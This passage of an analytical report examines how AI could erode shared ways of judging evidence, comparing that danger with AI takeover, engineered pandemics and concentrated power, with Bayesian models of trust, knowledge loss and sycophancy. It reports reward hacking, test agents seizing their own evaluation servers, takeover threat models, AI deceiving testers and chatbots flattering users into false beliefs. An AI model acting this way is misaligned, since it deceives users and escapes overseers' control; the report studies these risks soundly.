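Now suppose one developer accepts the broad definition and retrains its adviser to volunteer the best evidence from the other side. Supporters of the party that uses this adviser hear both cases, while the opposition's supporters still hear only one. The party loses ground and switches to a rival developer's product. Each party might prefer two candid advisers to two advocates, but neither gains by going first. Retraining one model doesn't solve this coordination problem, because the developers or the government would have to arrange for both advisers to change together.

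A comparison with lawyers makes this case more awkward for both definitions. Lawyers also serve rival clients and present one-sided evidence, and this often helps courts reach sound verdicts because there is a judge, rules of evidence apply, and both sides have to accept the result. If the two parties both trusted a scientific panel, their advisers might improve the debate by finding every weakness in the other side's case. The same adviser, following the same instructions, would then be broadly aligned in a country with such a panel and broadly misaligned in a country without one. Broad alignment therefore depends partly on the country. It can still be a good goal, but nobody could achieve it by working on AI systems alone.

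It also requires some account of people's real interests. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and that it isn't obvious what to align it with instead. Not being deluded may be an easier interest to agree on than most, since both parties presumably want to know whether the mosquito works, but they could still disagree about who is deluded.

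If "alignment" covers every good effect of AI on society, then epistemic collapse is an alignment failure by definition, but so are coups and unemployment. People who use this broad definition still recommend different work for different dangers. Sornette and colleagues, for example, say that what they call alignment failure needs governance that addresses amplification, complexity and the stability of regimes, not only the intentions of models.

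### Tools for telling what to trust

The mosquito case needs something like the missing judge. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five AI tools meant to make it easier to see what is trustworthy. Norman thinks these tools would probably prevent collapse if society adopted them, though they differ a good deal in how widely they must be adopted to work.

*Community notes for everything* would extend the notes on X to the whole internet. An AI writes a short note on a misleading claim, and a second model predicts whether readers across the political spectrum would find it helpful, so the note can appear before many people have voted on it. Forethought puts the cost at roughly one to ten cents for a tweet-length text, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Websites or browsers would have to display the notes, and readers would have to trust them. Since a note appears only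 if a large consensus would find it helpful, the system would show the fewest notes where people were most divided, and might show none on the mosquito.

*Rhetoric highlighting* marks sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a source they cite. It is more expensive. A person reads about 30 pages, or 600 sentences, in an hour. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per call, checking them would take three million tokens, which would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds at late-2025 prices. Forethought therefore expects the first heavy users to be people such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists. A version for writers would flag problems before publication, and could help even if readers had never heard of it.

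*Reliability tracking* collects a public figure's past statements and scores them on whether the factual claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true, and the person kept their promises. One assessment might cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Forethought expects cost to be less of a problem than lawsuits and opposition from unreliable people, who would have good reason to attack the ratings and might set up rival trackers. For controversial subjects, Forethought's best guess is to let users choose which sources to trust, to mark the claims as controversial, or both. But if users choose the sources, each party's supporters get ratings that favor their own experts, and if the claims are only marked as controversial, users learn nothing new.

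*Epistemic virtue evals* are tests of AI systems. In a flip test, the examiner swaps only the party or company associated with a position, or the opinion the user seems to hold, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Other tests check whether events to which the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, or whether a careful reader could take any of its sentences to say something false. Forethought admits that most people will never look up the scores, but the tests can still work if journalists publish them and developers want to do well. A flip test would quickly expose both mosquito advisers, though their users might not mind.

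*Provenance tracing* follows a claim back through its citations to the original data and detects circular citations along the way. It needs large public databases and a lot of cooperation from publishers, but it could help people who don't trust each other at all. For example, it might show both parties that their conflicting figures come from the same field trial, and at which step their analyses diverge.

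Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) places these five in a wider set that includes forecasting on demand, assistants that warn people before they do something they might regret, and a fast, cheap and neutral arbitrator for disputes. The two parties lack such an arbitrator, but they would still have to agree that it was neutral, so it would help to appoint it before the mosquito comes up. Marchal and colleagues also want systems for tracing provenance, and add "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Their AI agents would have to show competence, make claims that others could prove wrong, and have intellectual virtues.

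### Whether building them is alignment work

If alignment researchers would build these remedies anyway, epistemic collapse hardly needs separate ones. In another abstract from Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt divides the alignment work that AI could automate into experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to achieve it, and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. The evals fit easily, because a developer who wants an honest model can use a flip test to check for honesty and then train the model to do better, which is alignment work even in the narrow sense. Work on model specs fits too. Progress on Dai's metaphilosophy would also fit, since it would help specify what good reasoning is.

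The other four tools fit badly. Rhetoric highlighting works the same way on a newspaper column whether a person or a machine wrote it. Reliability tracking would be useful even if every AI system did exactly what its developers intended, because politicians would still break promises. The hard parts are winning readers' trust, getting browser makers and publishers to take part, and surviving libel suits. Training in machine learning does little to prepare people for any of these.

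The tools depend on alignment. A misaligned note-writing model could mislead everyone who relied on it, and it could do more harm as more people trusted it. Alignment research would therefore have to supply models that are fit to run the tools, along with a few of the tests. Product designers, publishers, courts and political parties would have to do most of the remaining work.

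## How epistemic breakdown could lead to catastrophe, compared with other routes

People can live for a long time in a society with no agreed way of settling disputes, and disagreement does not kill anyone directly. But epistemic collapse could become catastrophic by undermining the response to another crisis, leading to mass killing, making an error permanent, or shutting most people out of decisions.

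### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, superintelligence causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

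She sets her illustration of the second hypothesis in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of propaganda have left people too divided to restore order, governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

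The loss of trust is a risk factor in this disaster rather than its trigger, and it probably causes few of the deaths directly. Without the deepfakes there would still be a terrible blackout, but governments might end it in weeks. The story is only a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the hypothesis with simulations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that each step from a first failure to an existential catastrophe needs its own explanation, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. Each of the four routes from epistemic collapse to catastrophe has at least one step that is much harder to defend than the rest.

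### A failed response to another crisis

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They held workshops on imaginary crises. According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, these included a global health crisis, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. Such workshops can show how a response might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

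In a pandemic, health officials work out what people should do. Enough people then have to hear the advice, believe it and act on it before the virus spreads too far. After an epistemic collapse, many people would believe nobody, or believe a rival source that gives the opposite advice, and more people would die.

How much harm a given level of distrust does depends on the virus. Suppose a vaccine protects completely, and the people who refuse it live evenly spread among the rest. If an infected person would infect *R* others in an unprotected population, and a share *u* of people refuse the vaccine, then

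new infections per case ≈ *R* × *u*

and the outbreak dies out only if the result is below 1. When 30% of people refuse, a virus with an *R* of 3 gives 0.9 and disappears. A virus with an *R* of 4 gives 1.2 and keeps spreading, although the public is no more distrustful than before.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, builds her case on a threshold of this kind. She argues that societies now need more epistemic security to handle the crises they face. Her argument doesn't rely on people's access to reliable information being unusually bad or getting much worse. An intelligence explosion would presumably raise the threshold quickly, by bringing new dangers and leaving less time to agree on a response. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, adds that realistic fakes and growing distrust of government and news media are making epistemic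 security harder to defend.

This route is less plausible when the response to a threat doesn't depend on public belief. Vaccination requires millions of willing people, but governments can close airports even if many people doubt the threat. In a nuclear crisis, a few dozen officials with their own intelligence services may make all the important decisions, so public confusion would matter only if it spread to them or limited their options. The route is therefore more plausible for pandemics than for nuclear war. AI takeover falls in between, because a few executives might be able to switch off a dangerous system early on, but would need much wider cooperation once it had spread.

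### Mass violence

Fanatical belief could kill people more directly:

1. AI systems produce and test ideas much faster than people can, and keep the ones that spread best.
2. Some of these are conspiracy theories or absolutist creeds that blame a particular group.
3. They spread before the public has learned to recognise and resist them.
4. Believers gain control of an army, a militia or a weapon of mass destruction.
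5. They use it, and nobody stops them in time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for the first three steps. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they think ruinous beliefs have been held back because people who adopt them tend to do badly. They add that every ideology has needed living people to maintain it. AI could remove that limit by continuing to spread an ideology while its human followers died. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that faster cultural change would leave societies no time to develop "antibodies" like those they have slowly and painfully developed against spam and online radicalisation.

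Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected a smaller effect. He thought AI propaganda would make collective reasoning worse, but not massively worse, because the tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too. He still thought this mattered, because a society that is a little worse at noticing problems in general will be a little worse at noticing problems with AI. His forecast assumed gradual progress, so it is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion.

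The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because hatred alone rarely gives people the means to kill on a global scale. Even in Rwanda in 1994, the killers had the support of militias and officials, not just propaganda. A thousand fanatics could devastate the world with an engineered virus, but mainly because of the virus, since even a million with rifles could devastate only a country.

Fanaticism also doesn't fit the definition of epistemic collapse neatly, because members of a fanatical movement may agree completely about whom to believe. The breakdown is between the movement and everyone else. The two sides share no trusted court or newspaper that could refute the accusation before the killing starts. Even so, fanaticism is the route where belief comes closest to causing a catastrophe by itself.

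### Permanent error

Suppose a country has to decide whether AI systems can suffer. Different groups trust different experts, and the side that happens to win is wrong. It writes its answer into law and into the training of the AI systems that teach children and advise judges. These systems also write much of the text used to train their successors. Every available adviser tells anyone who wants to reopen the question why they are mistaken. After fifty years, hardly anyone wants to reopen it, because people's values have changed along with their beliefs.

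One real case shows part of this process on a small scale. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an unintended personality, which was volatile and manipulative and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

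But companies now usually modify their public models to prevent this, because people noticed Sydney and mostly didn't want it in their products. So the case is also an example of an error being corrected. An error would last only if people failed to notice it or came to like it.

Epistemic collapse might not lead to a single lasting error, because in a collapse people agree on too little. It could do so if people grew tired of confusion and accepted whoever offered certainty. Alternatively, the division itself could last, with each group's AI keeping its members loyal. In both cases, the most doubtful step is the assumption that nobody would ever put things right.

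### Exclusion from decisions

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue have less need to listen, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every state in that position. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get their money from the profits those systems generated and could automate their police and armies. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI what laws to pass, and the laws might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

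All this could happen while each AI system did what its operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as AI systems, and say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent the loss of human influence.

Confusion would make the loss harder to resist, because people can't easily contest a decision they can't follow. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the world is already in the early stages of the "singularity", which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. He drew this lesson from a mathematical proof produced largely by AI. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had accepted the proof, so mathematicians could rely on it before they understood it, but voters have no such program for checking a budget or a case for war.

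Still, people can have a say in decisions they don't understand. Few voters understand monetary policy, but they can remove a government when prices double. They would lose this power mainly because the government no longer needed their work or obedience. This route is therefore mostly gradual disempowerment, with epistemic collapse contributing to it.

Exclusion would also kill few people at first. In the most extreme version Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. They think this could plausibly end in extinction. For that to happen, people would also have to lose the property and public support that might otherwise keep them alive.

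### AI takeover, engineered pandemics and concentrated power

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made the case for expecting an AI takeover in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. He says a person who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one who tried to stop the US military.

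In his account, training rewards models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks this closely resembled an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

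Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he expects them to take more care, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He says any such number is a personal judgement, because no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports it. He expects some of the danger in the next six to twelve months and much of it later in the next three years.

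El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gave the coin flip as his estimate for the coming years without saying that it assumed the fastest development. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel summarising Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The one-in-three figure is the chance that AI could overthrow the government, not that it would.

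An engineered pandemic could happen without an AI that has goals of its own. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier and more infectious pathogens. The research she cites as a warning was about compounds similar to the nerve agent VX, so it supports concern about chemical weapons more directly than concern about viruses. But a successfully engineered virus could kill millions directly, whatever people believed, although distrust would make it harder to contain.

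Power could also become concentrated even if AI were perfectly obedient. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed human soldiers and police, who can join a revolt or refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with automated forces would have much less to fear, and might use AI surveillance to stop protests before they began.

The table compares these dangers with the four routes from epistemic collapse. Its entries are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

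| Route | Speed | Scale of deaths | Reversibility | Dependence on other failures | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed response to a crisis | Distrust grows over years, the crisis may take days or months | Part of the crisis's own toll, possibly many millions | Trust can return if enough people survive | Complete, since it needs a separate crisis | Health agencies, news media, online platforms, governments |
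| Mass violence through fanatical belief | Months to years | Thousands to millions, more with weapons of mass destruction | Societies can rebuild afterwards | High, since believers need weapons and a state that fails to stop them | Police, armies, courts, other countries |
| Permanent error | Years to decades | Possibly none | None, by definition | High, since every means of correction has to fail | Legislatures, courts and AI developers, if they act early |
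| Exclusion from decisions | Years to decades | Few at first, extinction in the extreme case | Possible while people keep votes, income or other leverage | High, since AI has to replace human work | Voters, legislatures, employers |
| AI takeover | Possibly very fast once AI is capable enough | Many people, possibly everyone | Probably none | Needs misaligned AI and failed safeguards | AI developers, their overseers, governments |
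| Engineered pandemic | Weeks to months after release | Millions to billions | Survivors can probably rebuild | Needs someone to make and release the pathogen | Laboratories, AI developers, health agencies |
| Concentration of power | Days for a coup, decades for a slow drift | From very few to many millions | Poor once AI replaces soldiers and police | Needs legal and military checks to fail | Legislatures, courts, armed forces, AI developers |

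On the measures in the table, epistemic collapse looks less dangerous by itself than AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. It also matters that a few companies could do a lot to prevent a takeover, while no small group could keep a whole society reasoning well.

Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For accumulative risks, she wants many separate bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many actors' behaviour, with much of the work of managing it coming after AI has entered the economy.

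### How the risks feed each other

A misaligned AI would have good reason to confuse people. According to El Diario de Sonora, Christiano expects AI systems that regard humans as obstacles to prefer a world in which someone has hacked or manipulated everything humans trust, or in which people are distracted. Such systems might also recruit human allies. A misaligned AI might only need to keep people from agreeing for a few weeks on whether strange reports from a data centre were true, rather than permanently destroy a society's ability to reason.

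Confusion could in turn make misaligned AI harder to stop. Suppose researchers find that a powerful model deceives its testers, and they ask for a pause that would cost the model's developer billions of dollars. The developer disputes the finding. Each side publishes a long technical analysis, written with AI, that hardly anyone can assess. Half the public decides that the warning is a rival company's trick, and the legislature does nothing.

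Christiano sees a similar difficulty later on. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that it could be hard to win enough support for shutting down dangerous systems, especially if the systems could disrupt people's efforts to coordinate. He also expects AI development to become so hard to follow that developers will rely on AI to review other AI. Experts, like the public, would then have to decide which AI to believe.

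Distrust could also protect people. A public that believed nothing an AI told it would be harder for a misaligned system to recruit, and might be quicker to demand a shutdown. Distrust becomes dangerous when people also disbelieve warnings about AI.

A badly designed remedy for epistemic collapse could contribute to a dictatorship. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, writes that if the market decides who gets to use highly persuasive AI, advertising becomes much more effective, but if only governments may use it, authoritarian rulers could use it to stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state with enough authority to protect culture from harmful AI influence would also have great authority over how its citizens understood the world.

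### Why shared causes do not make one risk

These dangers are so entangled that they are easy to treat as one. Competition between AI companies could lead both to careless training and to products that flatter their users. Persuasive AI could serve a misaligned system or an ordinary politician. In the full title of his post, Kokotajlo even asks whether persuasion tools could amount to "AI takeover without AGI or agency", though he later called that wording a mistake.

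Two dangers can share causes and still be separate. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but removing a lung tumour doesn't treat the heart disease. We can test whether two dangers are separate by asking if one would remain after the other was removed. Even if nobody ever built a misaligned system, two political parties with obedient AI advisers could split a country's voters over a malaria-fighting mosquito. And a misaligned AI could seize power from a well-informed public by hacking or by making new weapons, two of the other advantages that Christiano thinks AI could have over humanity.

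An invented example shows how the overlap can mislead. Suppose the chance of epistemic collapse is 50%, whether or not AI is aligned. The chance of an AI takeover is 10% without a collapse and 16% with one, so the overall chance of a takeover is 13%. A collapse also brings a 2% chance of catastrophic violence with no takeover, which adds one percentage point and makes the total risk 14%.

Perfect technical alignment would remove 13 of the 14 points. Preventing the collapse would remove four, three from takeover and one from violence. These add up to 17 because three of the points require both a misaligned AI and a collapse, and are counted twice. In this example the two risks are separate, since each can cause a catastrophe without the other, but most of the harm from epistemic collapse comes through misaligned AI.

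Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that it would be a mistake to treat misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition as one risk. These can interact, but they may have different causes and need different safeguards.

### Whether societies would recover

Societies have recovered from long periods of confusion and fanaticism, as Europe did after the witch trials. If they would recover again, epistemic collapse might be a disaster but not an existential one. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but a poor reason to expect it to last, since most of daily life returned to normal after Covid had reached nearly every country.

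In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues underestimate people's capacity to fight back. He says every feedback loop in their scenarios makes matters worse. This is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments, markets and culture might keep one another in check, though they conclude that the checks could backfire. But when citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and Jedlička reasonably asks why resistance would never succeed.

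However, he expects major social conflict and doesn't promise a peaceful recovery. He thinks the conflict may begin before the most powerful AI exists, because people act on what they believe is coming. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, if people believed that a statistics office published lies, they could stop answering its surveys, which would make its figures less reliable.

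Societies usually correct their errors. A false belief causes trouble and somebody notices, or a neighbouring country without the belief does better. Dissenters keep the old books, and convinced believers eventually die. To become permanent, an error would have to survive all of these pressures. AI could protect people from the practical consequences of being wrong. A single world power would leave no successful neighbour to copy. Automated police could stop dissenters from organising, and AI teachers could pass on the same doctrine for centuries.

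A single worldwide regime could bring about all these conditions, so their combination is less unlikely than it seems when each is considered separately. But in that case the concentration of power would make the error permanent, and epistemic collapse would at most have helped the regime gain power.

Temporary confusion can also have permanent effects. Suppose people lose any common way of judging evidence for five years, and during that time governments decide who will control superintelligence. If people recovered their judgement in the sixth year, they might no longer be able to reverse the decision.

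## Mathematical models of belief and knowledge when AI gives the advice

Propaganda could leave a public confused for years. Mathematical models can help show whether people could also lose a common way of judging evidence even if they reasoned well and their AI was honest. Models can do this because they make every assumption explicit, but they can't show whether the assumptions hold in any actual country. The first two examples below are this report's own and use invented numbers.

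### An honest AI with startling news

Suppose an AI announces that a popular painkiller causes dementia. The claim is true, but listeners previously gave it a 1% chance. They know that a source is either reliable or a manipulator. A reliable source always announces the claim if it is true and never if it is false. A manipulator, perhaps working for a rival drug company, announces it half the time whether or not it is true. This AI is reliable, but listeners can't observe this directly.

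Let *r* be a listener's trust, meaning the probability they give to the AI being reliable. The announcement could come about in three ways:

- The AI is reliable and the claim is true: 0.01 × *r*
- The AI is a manipulator and the claim happens to be true: 0.01 × (1 − *r*) × 0.5
- The AI is a manipulator and the claim is false: 0.99 × (1 − *r*) × 0.5

By Bayes' rule, the listener's new belief in the claim is the sum of the first two numbers divided by the sum of all three. The new trust is the first number divided by the sum of all three. For a listener who starts with 90% trust, the three numbers are 0.009, 0.0005 and 0.0495, which add up to 0.059. Belief in the claim is 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 16%, and trust drops to 0.009 / 0.059, or about 15%. A listener who starts with 99.9% trust ends up 95% sure of the claim.

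Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the painkiller and confirms the claim. The laboratory confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so its confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19. Later, a second laboratory with the same accuracy also confirms the claim.

| | Belief, starting from 99.9% trust | Trust | Belief, starting from 90% trust | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
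| Before the announcement | 1% | 99.9% | 1% | 90% |
| After the announcement | 95% | 95% | 16% | 15% |
| After one confirmation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 78% | 74% |
| After two confirmations | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

Both listeners reasoned perfectly from the same true statement, made by an AI that had done nothing wrong. Yet before the laboratories reported, one was nearly convinced and the other thought the AI was probably a manipulator. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) uses general axioms to derive a rule of this kind, in which a Bayesian with limited trust in a source revises that trust after every signal.

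The confirmations help only if they are independent. If the laboratory had asked the same AI to analyse its data, a manipulative AI could have fooled the laboratory too, and the confirmation would be weak evidence. If, before anyone has checked the first truth, the AI announces a second, unrelated one that also seemed 99% unlikely, the more doubtful listener's trust falls from 15% to about 0.4%. An intelligence explosion could bring many such announcements in a row.

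The results depend heavily on two of the assumptions, however. Someone who has noticed that astonishing claims now often turn out true might give the next one a 10% chance instead of 1%. Starting from 90% trust, that person would end up 68% sure of the claim and keep 64% trust. How often a manipulator would make the announcement matters even more. If the claim starts at 1% and a manipulator would announce it only 1% of the time, because nobody gains much from it, belief rises to 90% and trust doesn't fall at all. So the problem is greatest for claims that somebody has a motive to invent, such as that a product is deadly or an election was stolen, and small for something like an obscure theorem in geometry.

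### How long a reputation takes to build

Norman objected that an AI forecaster needs time to build a track record. Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions and is right either 95% or 80% of the time. A listener starts with even odds between the two and wants odds of 20 to 1 before relying on it. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the better forecaster by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.20, so they fall to a quarter, which undoes about eight correct answers. If the forecaster really is 95% accurate, the average gain per question, in logarithms, is

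0.95 × ln(1.19) + 0.05 × ln(0.25) ≈ 0.094

and since ln(20) is about 3.0, the listener needs about 32 resolved predictions on average.

Thirty-two predictions are not many, and a forecaster can make them all on the same day, but the answers can take much longer to arrive. Predictions about football matches could resolve in a weekend, while predictions about the effects of a pension reform might take twenty years. In an intelligence explosion, the developer might replace the forecaster several times before the answers came in, and listeners would have to guess how much of the old model's record applied to the new one.

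Real people also learn more slowly than they would if they followed Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have. If people never see the correct answers, they may not learn at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When people did not see the answers, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

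Trust may also fail to carry over to questions that nobody can check. An AI that is accurate about everything would build the same track record as one that is accurate when people can check it and slanted when they can't. Even a thousand resolved predictions would therefore not change the odds of which one people are dealing with. For trust to carry over, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope it will, people would need another reason to extend it, such as knowing how developers trained the AI.

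### Good advice that leaves less to learn from

In both examples, people struggle to work out how accurate an AI is. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, assumes that everyone already knows the AI's accuracy. It describes a danger that comes from good advice.

A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of her patient. When she studies a hard case, she mainly wants to help that patient, but she also learns a little that is useful to every other doctor. Nobody rewards her for this by-product. If an AI gives her the diagnosis, she has less reason to study the case, and other doctors lose what she would have discovered.

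In the model, people in each period choose how much effort *e* to put into learning. The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's best estimate of something that keeps changing. The next period's stock, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

where *λ* is the amount of public information a unit of effort produces, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. People put in more effort when general knowledge is plentiful, because it makes facts about their own case more useful. They put in less when the AI's advice about their own case is more accurate.

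Whether general knowledge can vanish depends on whether the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above or below 4. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is small, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, so with an elasticity of *ε*, effort is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2). The effort needed to replace obsolete knowledge is proportional to *X*². If the elasticity is 6, halving a small stock cuts effort to an eighth but the effort needed only to a quarter, so the stock keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls only by half, which is enough for the stock to recover.

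If the elasticity is above 4, a society whose knowledge falls below a threshold never recovers. More accurate AI advice raises that threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy the society loses its general knowledge however much it started with. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge settles above zero, but more accurate AI makes it settle lower. Under a technical condition, welfare in both cases rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then declines.

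The AI in this model is technically aligned, in that it gives each person an honest estimate with errors due only to chance. The result depends on two assumptions: that AI advises people about their own cases without discovering anything of general use, and that this advice is worthless to people without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the first assumption in an extension where AI also produces general knowledge, as programs can in mathematics, where other programs check the proofs. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level.

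*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for ruling out general knowledge produced by AI, a criticism the extension partly answers. It also points out that the elasticity of effort has not been measured. This problem is more serious, because the trap exists only when the elasticity is on one side of 4, and nobody knows which side any real profession is on. Acemoglu and colleagues note that institutions can make effort less elastic, for example by requiring a minimum number of years of medical training.

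Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts who never overlap. If some older people kept learning and teaching regardless of the reward, their effort would not shrink along with everyone else's, and it would have the same effect in the equation as general knowledge produced by AI. The trap at zero would disappear, but a society could still end up with very little knowledge.

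Other researchers have reached similar warnings in different ways. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because somebody still has to do the harder work of learning at first hand. In their version, people can also copy from an AI, which itself learns from the population. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds that once AI replaces more than a threshold amount of a user's exploration, the user's capacity to adapt to unfamiliar problems collapses, even though they may be finishing their current tasks faster.

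To prevent knowledge collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary moratorium on AI advice about individual cases, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, which a regulator could enforce by adding random noise. In the paper, the moratorium is needed only if knowledge has already fallen too low, although a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls the two-phase policy "necessary". Setting the cap would be risky. When a great many people pool their knowledge and the elasticity is above 4, the best cap is more than 80% of the way to the accuracy that causes collapse, so a regulator who overestimated that accuracy by a quarter could set the cap high enough to cause collapse.

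Improving how people share what they learn is safer, because in the basic model it always raises welfare. But the accuracy of AI advice that a large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so doubling that accuracy requires squaring the number of people.

"Knowledge collapse" in this sense differs from epistemic collapse because everyone in a community still hears and believes the same findings, but there are fewer and fewer of them. A society could lose its knowledge this way without any dispute about whom to trust, though few people would be left who could check an AI's claims.

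### Flattery and the perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how her chatbot chooses what to tell her. She starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round she says that they are safe or that they aren't, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, or makes something up if neither does.

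In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. They call this a "catastrophic" spiral, but the word refers to one person's confidence, not to deaths.

With these numbers, each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve. If the chatbot is always impartial, the chance that she ever reaches 99% is (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. If it is always sycophantic, she reaches 99% in half of all conversations, because her first opinion is equally likely to be danger or safety and the chatbot supports whichever she holds. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

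Chandra and colleagues then forbade the chatbot to make anything up. Spirals became rarer but didn't stop, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. In their settings, 40% of the evidence points to danger, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of two pieces does. A sycophantic chatbot will choose that piece for a user who has just said vaccines are dangerous. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false view, the replies of a chatbot that always flatters will on average push her further from the truth, although each reply is true. The two parties' advisers on the malaria mosquito worked in much the same way.

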